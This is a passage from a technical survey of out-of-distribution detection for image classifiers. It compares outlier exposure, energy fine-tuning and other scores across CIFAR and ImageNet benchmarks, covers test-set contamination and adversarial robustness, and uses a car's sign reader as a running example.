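Hendrycks and colleagues first tried to make outliers by adding noise to the training images, but the network memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. Recognising speckled pixels is a much easier way to reduce the loss than learning what the familiar classes look like.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Kimin Lee and colleagues, which trains an image generator to produce outliers near the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate rose from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC improved by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning the same network on real web images then reduced the false-alarm rate to 11.8%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the generator method, because Lee and colleagues had tuned it separately for each test set, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used one default setting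 throughout.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR of 78.5%. With 30 classes it reached 85.1%, and adding more classes barely helped. Training with 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked nearly as well as training with the much larger number used in the main experiments.

The outliers did not have to resemble the test images. The house-number network, trained with web photographs as outliers, detected emojis almost perfectly. But house numbers are an easy case, since nearly everything else looks unlike them. For text classifiers, the outliers had to be close to the training data in form. Without some preprocessing of the outlier text, the networks could pick up superficial cues and became weaker detectors. Giving extra weight to the hardest outliers improved detection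 of the hardest test images but slightly worsened detection of noise.

### Energy fine-tuning

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied outlier exposure to PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the density of images. They required each training image to have a higher log density than an outlier by a fixed margin. On house numbers the AUROC rose from 15.8%, far worse than guessing, to 75.8%. Energy fine-tuning, from Liu and colleagues, does something similar with the energy of a classifier. It keeps the cross-entropy term for training images and adds two penalties:

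penalty on a training image = max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
penalty on an auxiliary outlier = max(0, m_out − E(x))²

Two squared hinge terms are meant to push the energies of training images below a margin m_in and those of outliers above a margin m_out. Each term is zero when the energy is on the right side of its margin and otherwise grows with the square of the distance from it. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, but the energies themselves then drifted, and training was less stable.

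The main text of the paper lists candidates from −3 to −7 for m_in and from −15 to −27 for m_out. These ranges must be the wrong way round, because with m_in at −5 and m_out at −23, a training image and an outlier could both have an energy of −10 without incurring a penalty. The appendix has them in the order that makes sense, with a best m_in of −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and a best m_out of −5 for both.

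If the sign reader is trained with the CIFAR-10 margins, a clear stop sign with an energy of −9 gets a penalty of 196, so training pushes its energy down. The pizza advertisement with logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0 has an energy of −4.1 and gets no penalty. If its logits were 9, 6, 5 and 5, its energy would be −9.1 and its penalty about 17. Outlier exposure gives both versions of the advertisement the same loss, because that loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which are the same for both.

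Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with both methods on the same outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, with the same number of epochs and learning rate. The fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor. These are average miss rates at 95% ID kept, over six sets of unfamiliar images:

| Training images | Energy, no fine-tuning | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
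| House numbers | 13.83% | 4.03% | 2.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.01% | 8.53% | 3.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60% | 58.10% | 47.55% |

The 8.53% here and the 9.5% in the earlier table are both error rates for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, but they measure different kinds of error on different test images, and their closeness is a coincidence.

Energy fine-tuning had a lower miss rate than outlier exposure on all six test sets for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, more than half of its lead comes from images of house numbers, where it missed 28.97% and outlier exposure missed 65.91%. On the other five sets, its miss rate averaged 51.3%, against 56.5% for outlier exposure. Neither method was the best on every kind of image. The Mahalanobis score, which needs no retraining of the classifier, missed 21% of the resized LSUN scenes, while energy fine-tuning missed 65%.

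With outlier training, classification error on ordinary test images fell from 5.16% to 4.87% for CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.04% to 24.58% for CIFAR-100. Such training can still reduce accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance has changed.

The 3.32% calls for caution because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once, and their six test sets all look quite unlike CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues later tested the published energy network on CIFAR-100 images, and it missed 30% of them.

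The two methods performed about equally in that retest. With CIFAR-10, the energy network missed an average of 9.0% of outliers over seven test sets, and the outlier exposure network missed 8.3%. With CIFAR-100, the energy network missed 33.0% and the outlier exposure network 34.9%. The CIFAR-10 comparison probably favours outlier exposure, because that network's error rate of 4.26% matches that of the version Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers from the start.

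### What each loss teaches the network to rank

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each method would do with perfect training. If the training images and the auxiliary outliers are shuffled together, any image x has some probability p of having come from the training images. A binary classifier trained only to tell the two sets apart would ideally output p.

For energy fine-tuning, consider an energy E between the two margins. The expected penalty on the image is

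p × (E − m_in)² + (1 − p) × (m_out − E)²

which is smallest at the weighted average of the margins:

E = p × m_in + (1 − p) × m_out

With the CIFAR-10 margins, this is −5 − 18p. An image that surely came from the training set has an energy of −23, one that surely came from the outliers has −5, and the rest fall in between, with lower energy for higher p. The network can reach this energy by adding the same amount to every logit, which leaves its class probabilities unchanged. So ideal energy fine-tuning ranks images exactly as the binary classifier would, and the resulting score detects images that look like the auxiliary outliers.

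Squaring the penalties preserves the ranking of inputs between m_in and m_out. With plain hinges, the best energy would be m_in for every p above one half and m_out for every p below it, so all inputs on the same side of one half would get the same energy.

Outlier exposure has a different optimum. With probability p the network should predict the image's class as well as it can, and otherwise it should give every class 1/K. The best compromise is to mix the two answers in those proportions. If c is the probability of the top class for an image known to be in-distribution, then

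softmax confidence = p × c + (1 − p) / K

This score mixes two things: how much the image looks like training data, and how certain its class is. Here are four cases for a classifier with ten classes:

| Image | p | c | Ideal outlier exposure score | Ideal energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely ID, clear class | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −23 |
| Surely ID, unclear class | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | −23 |
| 30% likely to be ID, clear class if so | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.34 | −10.4 |
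| Surely an outlier | 0 | any | 0.10 | −5 |

Outlier exposure gives the second and third images the same score of 0.34, though their energies are far apart and one image is certainly familiar while the other probably isn't.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose a network identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins, and poker chips serve as the auxiliary outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best possible prediction for a photograph of that side is an equal probability for each country, even though the photograph is an ordinary training image. Outlier exposure teaches the network to make the same prediction for a poker chip. No threshold on softmax confidence can therefore separate the two images, although energy fine-tuning could do so easily.

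Whether mixing class certainty into the score is a defect depends on the task. A car has little use for a sign it can't read, even one from a familiar source, so it loses nothing by rejecting it. But if engineers want to know specifically whether the car has left its familiar surroundings, including class certainty makes that harder to tell.

These results assume ideal networks with unlimited data. Real networks fall short of this ideal, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found only small practical differences between methods. They compared outlier exposure with adding a "none of these" class and with giving the network a separate output for the binary decision. Averaged over five combinations of training images and outliers, all three methods had miss rates between 18% and 20%, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier.

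### When the stand-ins are a poor match

If the auxiliary outliers represent the unknown inputs well, p is the best possible score. Otherwise, p measures resemblance to outliers that differ from those inputs. The class certainty in outlier exposure is then a partial safeguard, since it does not depend on the choice of outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by using house numbers as the only outliers for CIFAR-10. After training, outlier exposure missed 0.03% of new house numbers. On seven other kinds of unfamiliar image it missed 64% on average, against 66% for an ordinary classifier, so it had learned to detect almost nothing but house numbers. On uniform noise it missed 92%, against the ordinary classifier's 76%. The network with a separate binary output missed 73% on average using that output alone. Multiplying the output by class certainty reduced this to 46%, but for the network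 with a "none of these" class, adding class certainty raised the average miss rate from 54% to 63%.

House numbers are a deliberately bad choice of stand-in outliers. A more realistic test replaces one large, varied collection with another. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this with OpenImages, about nine million photographs that they shrank to the size of CIFAR images. The table shows the percentage of outliers missed when 95% of in-distribution inputs are kept. The softmax confidence column gives a range where the two sets of experiments used slightly different ordinary classifiers.

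| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence, no outliers | Outlier exposure: Tiny Images → OpenImages | Energy fine-tuning: Tiny Images → OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and faces | 76–84% | 0.7% → 0.5% | 1.2% → 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 48% | 2.0% → 9.6% | 1.6% → 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 60–63% | 26.1% → 54.1% | 30.0% → 65.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 81–82% | 79.8% → 84.6% | 84.3% → 92.8% |

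With OpenImages, both methods still catch faces and most house numbers, but they lose most of their benefit on the near test sets. Energy fine-tuning even misses more CIFAR-100 images than an ordinary classifier that has never seen an outlier. The theory predicts this result. The two CIFAR sets come from the same source and look alike, so a network that separates CIFAR-10 from OpenImages should place a CIFAR-100 picture on the CIFAR-10 side. The experiment isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks trained with OpenImages also used stronger image distortions. Random variation is unlikely to explain the result, though, since five runs of outlier exposure with OpenImages had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on CIFAR-100.

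In the founding experiments, 80 Million Tiny Images was an unusually good match for CIFAR because CIFAR's images came from it. After Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, the rest had the same resolution and processing as the familiar images, and very likely showed many of the same kinds of object as the near test set. The equivalent for the sign reader would be millions of crops from the car's own cameras, showing everything except the four signs.

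### Finding and making outliers now

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu exposed offensive and prejudiced pictures in it. In 2022 Bitterwolf and colleagues knew of no established replacement for CIFAR experiments, so they used OpenImages as the next best option. A new method that trains on OpenImages is therefore at a disadvantage when compared with older published results, even if it is just as good.

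The size of the outlier set is probably the least of the problems. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler task, in which one class of images is normal and every other class is an anomaly. A standard classifier trained to distinguish the normal class from just 256 random web images beat the best previous methods on ImageNet. Even a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3%. The networks needed more outliers when the normal images covered many classes, as they would for most cameras on a vehicle. Random web images were also not very informative as outliers for textures or photographs of factory parts, where a defect may be a small scratch on a screw.

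Hidden cues are harder to deal with. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the familiar images and the outliers were resized with different software, a network can separate the two perfectly by the traces this leaves, and then fail on every new test set. The failure is the same as with the noisy images, but a person looking at the pictures might never notice the cue. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the problem more generally. When the outliers come from another dataset, the detector tends to overfit to the difference in appearance between the datasets. A sign reader trained on crops from its own camera as familiar images and web photographs as outliers might learn only to recognise its own camera. It would then accept the horse-crossing sign and might reject a stop sign after a change of lens.

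One way to avoid this is to make the outliers from the training images, so that both share a camera and a file format. In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) do this with simple transformations such as rotations and edge filters. They replace the two hinge terms of energy fine-tuning with a loss that creates an "energy barrier" between the original and altered images, and they report matching or beating leading methods after ten epochs of tuning. A likely reason this works when added noise did not is that a rotated photograph still has natural-looking pixels, so the network has to use the shapes in it.

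The transformations need care, because a rotated image often still shows the same object. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the altered images as lying between familiar and unfamiliar. This matters for the sign reader, because a stop sign on a leaning post looks rotated and the car should still obey it.

Other methods create artificial feature vectors, often called virtual outliers, inside the network instead of using outlier images. Researchers also use this technique in object detectors. *BootOOD* (2025) derives pseudo-outlier features from the features of the training images and needs no real outliers. It argues that even a carefully chosen outlier collection may miss the fine distinctions that matter for near-OOD images, and that accommodating many kinds of outlier can reduce the classifier's accuracy. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), a 2025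 method by Li and Zhang generates virtual outliers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves a point as if it were a particle rolling over a landscape. The point travels far between samples, so the resulting set is varied. For road scenes, some researchers paste cut-out objects into street photographs.

Synthetic outliers remove the need for a suitable outlier collection and avoid the worst hidden cues. The dependence that Bitterwolf and colleagues proved remains, because their derivation holds for any set of outliers, including generated ones. The energy still ranks inputs by how much they resemble the training data rather than the generator's output. Recent work still treats this as a central weakness. *GAFD-CC* (2025), which proposes a detector that needs no outliers, says the effectiveness of outlier exposure depends on how representative the auxiliary data are. *Out-of-Distribution Object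 Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses outlier exposure and reports the same sensitivity.

I expect the best outliers for the sign reader to be the crops that the car's software already cuts out by mistake or can't match to a class, such as advertisements, tree bark, and signs from outside the four classes.

The engineers could collect these images with the same camera and the same resizing, and the images would include many real near-OOD signs. The collection would still lack any kind of sign that no car in the fleet has passed.

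## Retests with larger images, cleaner test sets and changed conditions

Most of the experiments so far used photographs only 32 pixels wide. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) tested softmax confidence, ODIN and many other detectors on images of up to 96 by 96 pixels. They set each detector's threshold with one collection of unfamiliar images and measured its accuracy on another. As the images became larger and more realistic, accuracy quickly approached that of random guessing. This test is harsher than AUROC because a detector can rank images well and still fail when its threshold doesn't carry over to a new collection. The study predates the energy score and didn't include outlier exposure, but later retests covered both methods.

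### From CIFAR to ImageNet

For version 1.5 of OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods under the same conditions. These are their AUROCs, first for near-OOD images and then for far-OOD ones:

| Familiar images | Softmax confidence | Energy | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 87.6% / 91.2% | 94.8% / 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 88.3% / 81.4% |
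| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% / 90.1% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 84.8% / 89.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% / 85.2% | 75.9% / 89.5% | not tested |

On near-OOD images, energy and softmax confidence are within one AUROC point of each other in every row. On far-OOD images, energy is better by about four points on the full ImageNet. A car that switched from softmax confidence to energy might therefore detect more far-OOD inputs, such as tree bark, but probably not more near-OOD inputs, such as horse-crossing signs. AUROC may understate the gain, as it did in the original energy experiments, where the miss rate improved much more than AUROC.

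On near-OOD images, outlier exposure beats softmax confidence from an ordinary network by seven or eight points for the CIFAR networks, but by only 1.5 points with 200 ImageNet classes. On far-OOD images in the ImageNet test, it does slightly worse than softmax confidence.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the choice of auxiliary outliers. These came from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet, is also drawn from ImageNet. The training and test classes don't overlap, which is an improvement on the first OpenOOD, but the images still look alike. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the outliers for the 200-class network, which were the other 800 ImageNet classes, also share a source with one of the near-OOD test sets and helped much less.

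Zhang and colleagues didn't try outlier exposure on the 1,000-class network. They found it hard to collect outliers that don't overlap with the test images, and they knew of no outlier exposure method that had worked at that scale. Images outside a network's classes become harder to find as the number of classes grows.

They also left out a resized version of the LSUN scenes, because the resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. Resized LSUN scenes were among the six test sets used to calculate the 3.32% miss rate for energy fine-tuning.

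No method was best on every dataset. ASH removes most of a network's late-layer activations and simplifies the rest before computing a score. It scored highest on the full ImageNet, with 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD ones, but it reached 75.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, 13 points below softmax confidence.

### When familiar objects look different

The ID images in all of these tests were ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues also ran a *full-spectrum* test, which adds images of known classes whose appearance has changed and still counts them as ID. Some of the added images have artificial noise, blur or bad weather (ImageNet-C). Others are artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) or newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2). The detector should accept all of these, as it should the foggy stop sign, and reject only new classes.

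On the full ImageNet, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD images. For most other detectors, near-OOD AUROC also fell by more than ten points. Outlier exposure has no result here because nobody trained it on the 1,000 classes.

Softmax confidence does much worse on the changed images than the overall AUROC of 60.8% suggests. The enlarged ID set has 45,000 ordinary photographs and about 50,000 changed ones. AUROC over a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so the overall figure implies about 47% for the changed images alone. This means softmax confidence tends to be slightly lower for a changed picture of a known object than for a picture of an unknown one.

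The closest figures for energy come from Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*. They asked how well each score separates new classes from changed images of known classes, and averaged the AUROC over 13 convolutional networks:

| Changed images of known classes | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur, weather and similar (ImageNet-C) | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 48.0% | 38.9% |
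| Sketches | 46.4% | 39.9% |

Energy does worse in every row. In the first, its ranking is close to chance. In the second, it rates the artwork of a known object as more anomalous than the photograph of an unknown object about 61% of the time. If the sign reader behaved the same way, a threshold strict enough to reject most horse-crossing signs would also reject most stop signs in fog.

Zhang and colleagues consider this a failure. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown, and a system that rejects the picture gains nothing from a classifier that can still recognise the dog. But the classifier often gets such images wrong, and its accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary photographs to 54.4% when the changed images were added, which implies about 35% on the changed images alone. A car that rejected those images would usually be discarding a wrong answer. Whether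 that is a failure depends on whether the detector is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs or classification errors.

Training with AugMix, which mixes each training image with distorted copies of itself, raised the full-spectrum figure for softmax confidence on near-OOD images from 60.8% to 63.1%. The gain was larger for SHE, a detector that compares an image's internal features with a stored template for each class. Its figure rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test.

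### Test sets with familiar objects in them

Some of the apparent misses in ImageNet tests were correct decisions. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Test set | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
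| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the category itself was familiar under another name. For example, Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay. In other images the familiar object appeared by accident, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra among the pictures of striped textures.

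Out-of-distribution test images that contain familiar objects penalise good classifiers. One test picture shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, which counted as a miss. ResNet-50, an older network, recognised nothing, and its low confidence counted as a success. In the Species set, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector apparently missed contained a familiar object.

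Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the miss rate on the same vision transformer by 25.6 points for softmax confidence and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and made the difference between them look smaller.

The audit also affects the OpenOOD results, because SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. A perfect detector could only guess on the 41.6% of SSB-hard images that are actually in-distribution, which would limit its AUROC on that set to about 79%. Averaging this with a perfect score on the other set gives a ceiling of about 90%. The 76% average for softmax confidence and energy is still poor, but less so when compared with this ceiling than with 100%.

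The other near-OOD set is NINCO, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built as a replacement. They checked every image and dropped the ambiguous ones. The set has 5,879 images in 64 classes. On this cleaner set, whether energy or softmax confidence did better depended on how the network had been trained. The table shows miss rates when 95% of ID images are kept, averaged over the 64 classes. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes.

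| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 51.9% | 36.9% |
| Vision transformer, not pretrained | 69.5% | 68.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 47.2% | 43.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B, not pretrained | 64.7% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 72.4% | 77.9% |

Energy had the lower miss rate on eight of the nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but on only one of the twelve without pretraining. It had the higher AUROC on only four of those nine pretrained networks. With energy, the pretrained transformer DeiT3 had a better miss rate (56.3% against 61.8%) but a worse AUROC (74.9% against 81.1%). An engineer choosing between the two scores would have to test them on the network and at the threshold the car will use.

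The NINCO team found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come mainly from the networks having already seen some of the "unknown" classes during pretraining.

Miss rates for some classes were also far above the average. The best combination in the study, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, had an average miss rate of 27.5%, but it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks tend to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they tend to confuse with bagels. The equivalent for the sign reader would be an unknown sign with the same shape and colours as a known one.

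Some detectors also failed on images that should be easy to reject. On a ConvNeXt without pretraining, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white or grey image as in-distribution, while softmax confidence accepted none. A covered lens or a broken camera can produce such images, so they belong in the test set for a car's detector, even though benchmark averages would not include them.

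### New objects or new pictures

NINCO removes familiar objects, but most of its images come from sources other than ImageNet, such as the nature site iNaturalist. A detector could therefore succeed partly by detecting differences in photographic style. Yang and colleagues avoided this in ImageNet-OOD by taking the new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected images in the same way as for the 1,000-class ImageNet.

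They then removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of a known one. They also removed all living things, because the category tree behind ImageNet handles them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't list "herbivore" as a parent of "cattle". After about 26 hours of manual selection and review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both this set and NINCO among its datasets.

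On OpenImage-O, an older test set from a different source, energy had an average AUROC of 87.6% and softmax confidence 84.6%. That advantage almost disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where energy had 79.9% and softmax confidence 79.8%. None of the other seven detectors in the study beat softmax confidence by even one point.

This comparison changes the objects as well as the style of the pictures, so it doesn't prove on its own that energy responds to style. Yang and colleagues therefore compared new classes with artistic renditions of known classes at equal visual distance from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network. Energy still detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. The researchers also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still identified it correctly with 98% confidence, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images that ranked as less familiar than the photograph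 by energy score fell from 99% to 83.7%.

They also ran several detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so no image should be more familiar to them than another. As expected, the detectors scored near chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and accepted noisy ones. At least part of their response to blur and noise therefore doesn't depend on what the network learned from its training images.

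Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) report similar measurements in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, although they seem to disagree with these findings, since they recommend energy and the closely related largest-logit score. On an ordinary ResNet-50, energy beat softmax confidence by 6.5 points at detecting artistic renditions and by 3.4 points at detecting corrupted images. For new ImageNet classes, energy was slightly behind on the easy set, with 79.8% against 80.2%, and almost exactly the same on the hard one.

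The disagreement is about what counts as a success. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car whose network was trained on daytime images and now has to work at night. The categories are the same, but the network will probably make more mistakes, so they want the detector to raise an alarm. Energy is the better choice for that purpose. For an engineer who wants to find new kinds of sign, the same sensitivity to changed conditions causes false alarms.

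### Why outlier exposure struggled at scale

Wang and colleagues first repeated the usual small-image tests, and outlier exposure did better than expected. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 98.6% across six kinds of unfamiliar image, compared with 93.4% for softmax confidence on an ordinary network and 94.5% for energy.

The next tests used larger images and two sources of auxiliary outliers: the Places scenes and YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. The table gives the AUROC with the largest logit as the score. In the first two rows, the detector should flag the changed images.

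| Images to detect | No outliers | Places as outliers | YFCC-15M as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | 67.92% | 61.77% | 64.12% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 86.71% | 80.53% | 82.01% |
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.28% | 82.42% | 79.37% |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.05% | 75.58% | 72.55% |
| New bird species, hard | 79.33% | 73.83% | 70.28% |
| New car models, hard | 82.24% | 78.69% | 71.34% |
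| New aircraft types, hard | 82.55% | 79.19% | 66.63% |

The network trained without outliers does best in every row except the two for new ImageNet classes, where training with Places as outliers helps a little. According to the NINCO audit, about half of the images in those two test sets show objects from the training classes, so small differences there mean little. On aircraft, training with YFCC-15M made the result almost 16 points worse.

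Wang and colleagues attribute the results to how closely the auxiliary outliers resemble the OOD test images. In the small-image experiments, they searched for the training images most similar to the OOD test images, judged by the network's internal features. The matches came from the auxiliary outliers, so the network had been trained on images similar to those in the test. In the large-image experiments, the matches did not consistently come from the auxiliary outliers. AUROC also fell as the distance between the auxiliary outliers and the test images grew, whichever of two distance measures was used.

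A correlation of this kind could have other causes, but one comparison is closer to an experiment. Outlier exposure did worse for the CIFAR-10 network when YFCC-15M replaced the usual 300,000 random images, although the new collection was about 50 times larger. This fits the earlier finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues that training with outliers teaches a network to recognise things that look like those outliers.

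It doesn't fully explain why outlier exposure would do worse than training without outliers. One possible reason is that a collection as large as YFCC-15M contains many pictures of birds, cars and aircraft. If some of them belong to known classes, the network is trained to be confident about one picture and unsure about another just like it. The sign reader would have the same problem if its collection of miscellaneous roadside crops still contained a few thousand stop signs.

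### The network matters as much as the score

The NINCO results suggested that no score is best for every network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) tested this with about 20 scores on a small convolutional network trained from scratch and a large pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet.

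Their main metrics measure the errors that remain as a detector accepts more inputs, starting with the least suspicious. They excluded familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that a score's handling of ordinary mistakes couldn't affect its results. For each test, they identified all the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best, rather than a single winner.

On the convolutional network, energy was consistently in the top group for near-OOD images. As the images became less similar to the training data and the number of classes grew, scores that use internal features performed best. On the vision transformer, the most consistent scores were GradNorm, which uses gradients, and a score that measures how well the features can be reconstructed from a compressed version.

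Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace this to the way training arranges the features. In the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, each class forms a tight cluster and the correct logit is much larger than the others, so energy separates familiar from unfamiliar images well. The fine-tuned transformer keeps more of the structure from its earlier training. Its clusters are looser, and its logits carry less of the useful information.

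This is compatible with the large gain from energy on NINCO's pretrained transformer, since the Mahalanobis score, which uses features, did even better. But the 2026 comparison didn't include outlier exposure or the full ImageNet, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that the results may not transfer to newer networks or object detection.

### Worst-case inputs

All of these tests use images that nobody altered to fool the detector. Small deliberate changes to an unfamiliar image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network confident about it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, measured how badly this affects detectors based on CIFAR-10 networks, and how much different defences help. The table shows miss rates at 95% ID kept, averaged over six kinds of unfamiliar image:

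| Method | Unaltered | Worst of 75 corruptions | Deliberately altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50.54% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 56.25% | 99.94% |
| ACET | 12.28% | 66.93% | 74.45% |
| CCU | 3.39% | 56.76% | 99.91% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% |

These tests did not include the energy score. It uses the same logits as softmax confidence, so it probably wouldn't hold up much better without a defence.

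The failures in the middle column can occur without an attacker who knows the network. Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each unfamiliar image, with different kinds and amounts of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, and kept the one that the detector scored as least unusual. With outlier exposure, the detector still failed to flag at least one version of more than half of the images. A car sees a roadside advertisement in many frames under slightly different conditions, and if the detector checks each frame separately, one miss is enough to let the advertisement through.

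Most random outliers are easy to reject, so a network learns little from them. ACET and ATOM both include altered outliers in training. The simplest way to alter them is to change each random outlier at every training step so that the current network scores it as familiar as possible, then train the network to reject the altered version.

ATOM therefore selects its outliers. Its network has an extra "none of these" class for them, and the probability of that class is the suspicion score. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM scores 400,000 outliers with the current network, sorts them from least to most suspicious, and trains on a block of 100,000. The block starts an eighth of the way down the list for CIFAR-10 and halfway down for CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 outliers are only moderately hard to detect.

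Both parts were necessary. Removing the selection raised the miss rate on deliberately altered images by about 24 percentage points, and removing the altered images from training returned it to almost 100%.

ACET's robustness came with more misses on unaltered images, at 12.28% against 3.66% for outlier exposure. ATOM was robust without this increase in misses, and Chen and colleagues report that it also preserved classification accuracy. However, ATOM takes longer to train, and its results were weaker with more classes. On CIFAR-100, it missed 32% of unaltered images, 39% of deliberately altered ones and 93% in the corruption test.

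These figures show only how ATOM performed against the attacks that Chen and colleagues tried. A certified bound is stronger because it proves that confidence stays below a certain value for every image within some distance of a given one, including images that no known attack would find.

One way to obtain such a bound is to replace each pixel with an interval and follow the intervals through the network. Suppose a first-layer unit computes 2a − b from two pixels, a and b. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the result lies between 0.4 and 1.0. Repeating this for every unit in every layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence. In an ordinary network, the intervals widen at each layer, so the limit is usually far too high to be useful. Engineers have to train the network to keep the intervals narrow, which restricts what it can learn and can make it worse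 at both classification and ordinary detection.

A less demanding option is to certify only a separate, simpler network that estimates p, the probability that an image is familiar. The main classifier stays as it is, and the system combines its confidence c with p using the earlier formula for ideal outlier exposure, p × c + (1 − p) / K. Because c can't exceed 1, a certified limit on p also limits the combined confidence. With ten classes and a proof that p stays below 0.3, the combined confidence stays below 0.3 + 0.7/10, or 37%, even if an attacker fully controls c. If the car accepts only readings with confidence above 50%, no change within the certified distance can get that image accepted. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, who published a certified detector in 2022, described its guarantee as "(almost) for free".

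CCU guarantees low confidence only for images far from the training data. It does this with simple density models of the training images and the outliers, which addresses the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, CCU did slightly better than outlier exposure in ordinary detection. But it missed 99.91% of the deliberately altered images, which were close to real photographs and so not covered by the guarantee. Interval bounds cover small changes to each pixel around a particular image, but not fog or a new lens, which change the pixels by much more.

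## The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Softmax confidence, energy and the Mahalanobis score all failed somewhere in the retests, and the usual response is to look for a better score, network or test set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think this is a mistake. In their view, a classifier that only ever had to tell known classes apart has no reason to learn what sets an unknown class apart from them, and no formula applied to its outputs can make up for that. (This is Yucen Lily Li, not Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the energy paper.)

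### What the scores measure

A score based on logits mostly reflects how well an input fits one of the known classes. A score based on features, such as the Mahalanobis score, reflects how far the input's features lie from those of the training images. But the engineer wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. A poor fit or a large distance often coincides with a different distribution, which is why the scores work as well as they do, but nothing guarantees that it will.

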